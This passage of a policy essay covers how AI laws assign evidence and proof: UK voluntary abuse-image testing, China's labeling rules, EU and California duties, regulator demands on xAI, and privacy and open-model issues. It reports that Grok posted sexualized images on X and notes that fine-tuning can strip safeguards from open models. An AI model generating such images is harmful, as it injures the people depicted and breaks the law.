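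The British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that permits approved testers to check whether a model can produce child abuse images by trying to generate them. The amendment doesn't require such testing. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that it should be mandatory, since a developer could otherwise choose not to look for a problem it would have to fix.

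China's labeling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content. They also require hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider and give the content a reference number. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and mark content as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated. The rules include no label certifying that content did not come from AI.

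| Law | Claim it affects | Who has to show what | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Item and capability | The injured person shows a defect, unless the court presumes one | Account logs, independent records and safety tests |
| AI Act, logging | Item and period, for high-risk uses | The provider shows that the system can log events and that it kept the logs | Technical documents and the stored logs |
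| AI Act, marking | Item | The provider shows that it marks outputs | Detector results on new and edited outputs |
| AI Act, ban on abusive imagery | Capability | A regulator shows a banned purpose or inadequate safeguards | Filter tests and records of fixes |
| California SB 942 | Item, except for text | A public attorney shows a violation | A working public tool and marked files |
| UK authorized testing | Capability | Nobody, because testing is voluntary | An authorized tester's report |
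| China's labeling rules | Item | The provider shows that it labels content and keeps the required logs | Labeled files and six months of logs for unlabeled versions |

### What regulators demanded from xAI

The sexualized pictures that Grok posted on X led several governments to make demands before they had finished investigating. On January 2, 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the pictures. Ofcom gave X until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. On January 16, California's attorney general demanded in a cease-and-desist letter that xAI stop creating and distributing illegal sexual images and confirm within five days what steps it was taking.

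A company can answer such demands with evidence it has, such as changes to its filters, test results and the number of accounts it has suspended. It doesn't have to prove that Grok never made an illegal image. But a list of precautions doesn't show that they work, so a regulator would still need to test the system or examine its outputs.

The European Commission's order to preserve data about Grok should stop X from deleting records that investigators may need, but it doesn't require the company to establish anything about the images.

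The Dutch court went further and ordered the companies to stop Grok from making the images, with penalties of €100,000 a day for violations. Enforcing the injunction takes only one authentic image that Grok made after the order took effect. The companies bear the financial risk that such an image will appear, though they never have to prove that Grok made none.

### Privacy, small developers and open models

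A duty to keep evidence can affect people outside a dispute. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI had to keep chats that its users thought they had deleted for more than four months. The news organizations said they had at first asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting the logs, but OpenAI said it couldn't. If a provider can run such a search, a court could order it to keep only the relevant chats, which would protect most users. But the provider would be searching for evidence against itself, and it might miss reworded articles. A court could have an independent expert test the search on known examples before the provider deletes the other chats.

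Storage costs are a weak objection for a large company. At 2 kilobytes per answer, the hypothetical provider would accumulate about 370 terabytes in six months. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would cost about $7,400 a month. Securing the data and preparing it for a court takes more work. An OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one person spending a fifth of their time on it. The plaintiffs dispute the engineer's estimates.

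A small developer may have nobody to do this work, and a presumption could hurt it even if its product is safe. Some of the laws allow for this. California's law applies only above 1 million monthly users, and the EU directive limits disclosure to what is proportionate. The directive also lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software in a larger product agree not to seek repayment from that company for damage the software causes, though the injured person can still sue the company.

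Developers of open models face duties they can't fully carry out. The AI Act's marking duty covers open-source systems, yet anyone running a downloaded model can usually switch off its watermark. California requires providers to make licensees keep the system's ability to add a hidden disclosure. If a provider discovers that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours, but this doesn't delete the downloaded model. From January 2027, California also bars sites that host models for download from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required disclosures, which should affect ordinary users more than people determined to avoid the rule.

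The EU's liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model therefore has some protection, while a company that builds a paid chatbot on it can be liable for the chatbot. The ban on abusive imagery is harder to apply to open models, because a safeguard that works on the developer's website may disappear when somebody fine-tunes a copy. If regulators consider a safeguard reasonable only when users can't remove it, they could effectively ban the release of open image models that can draw people.
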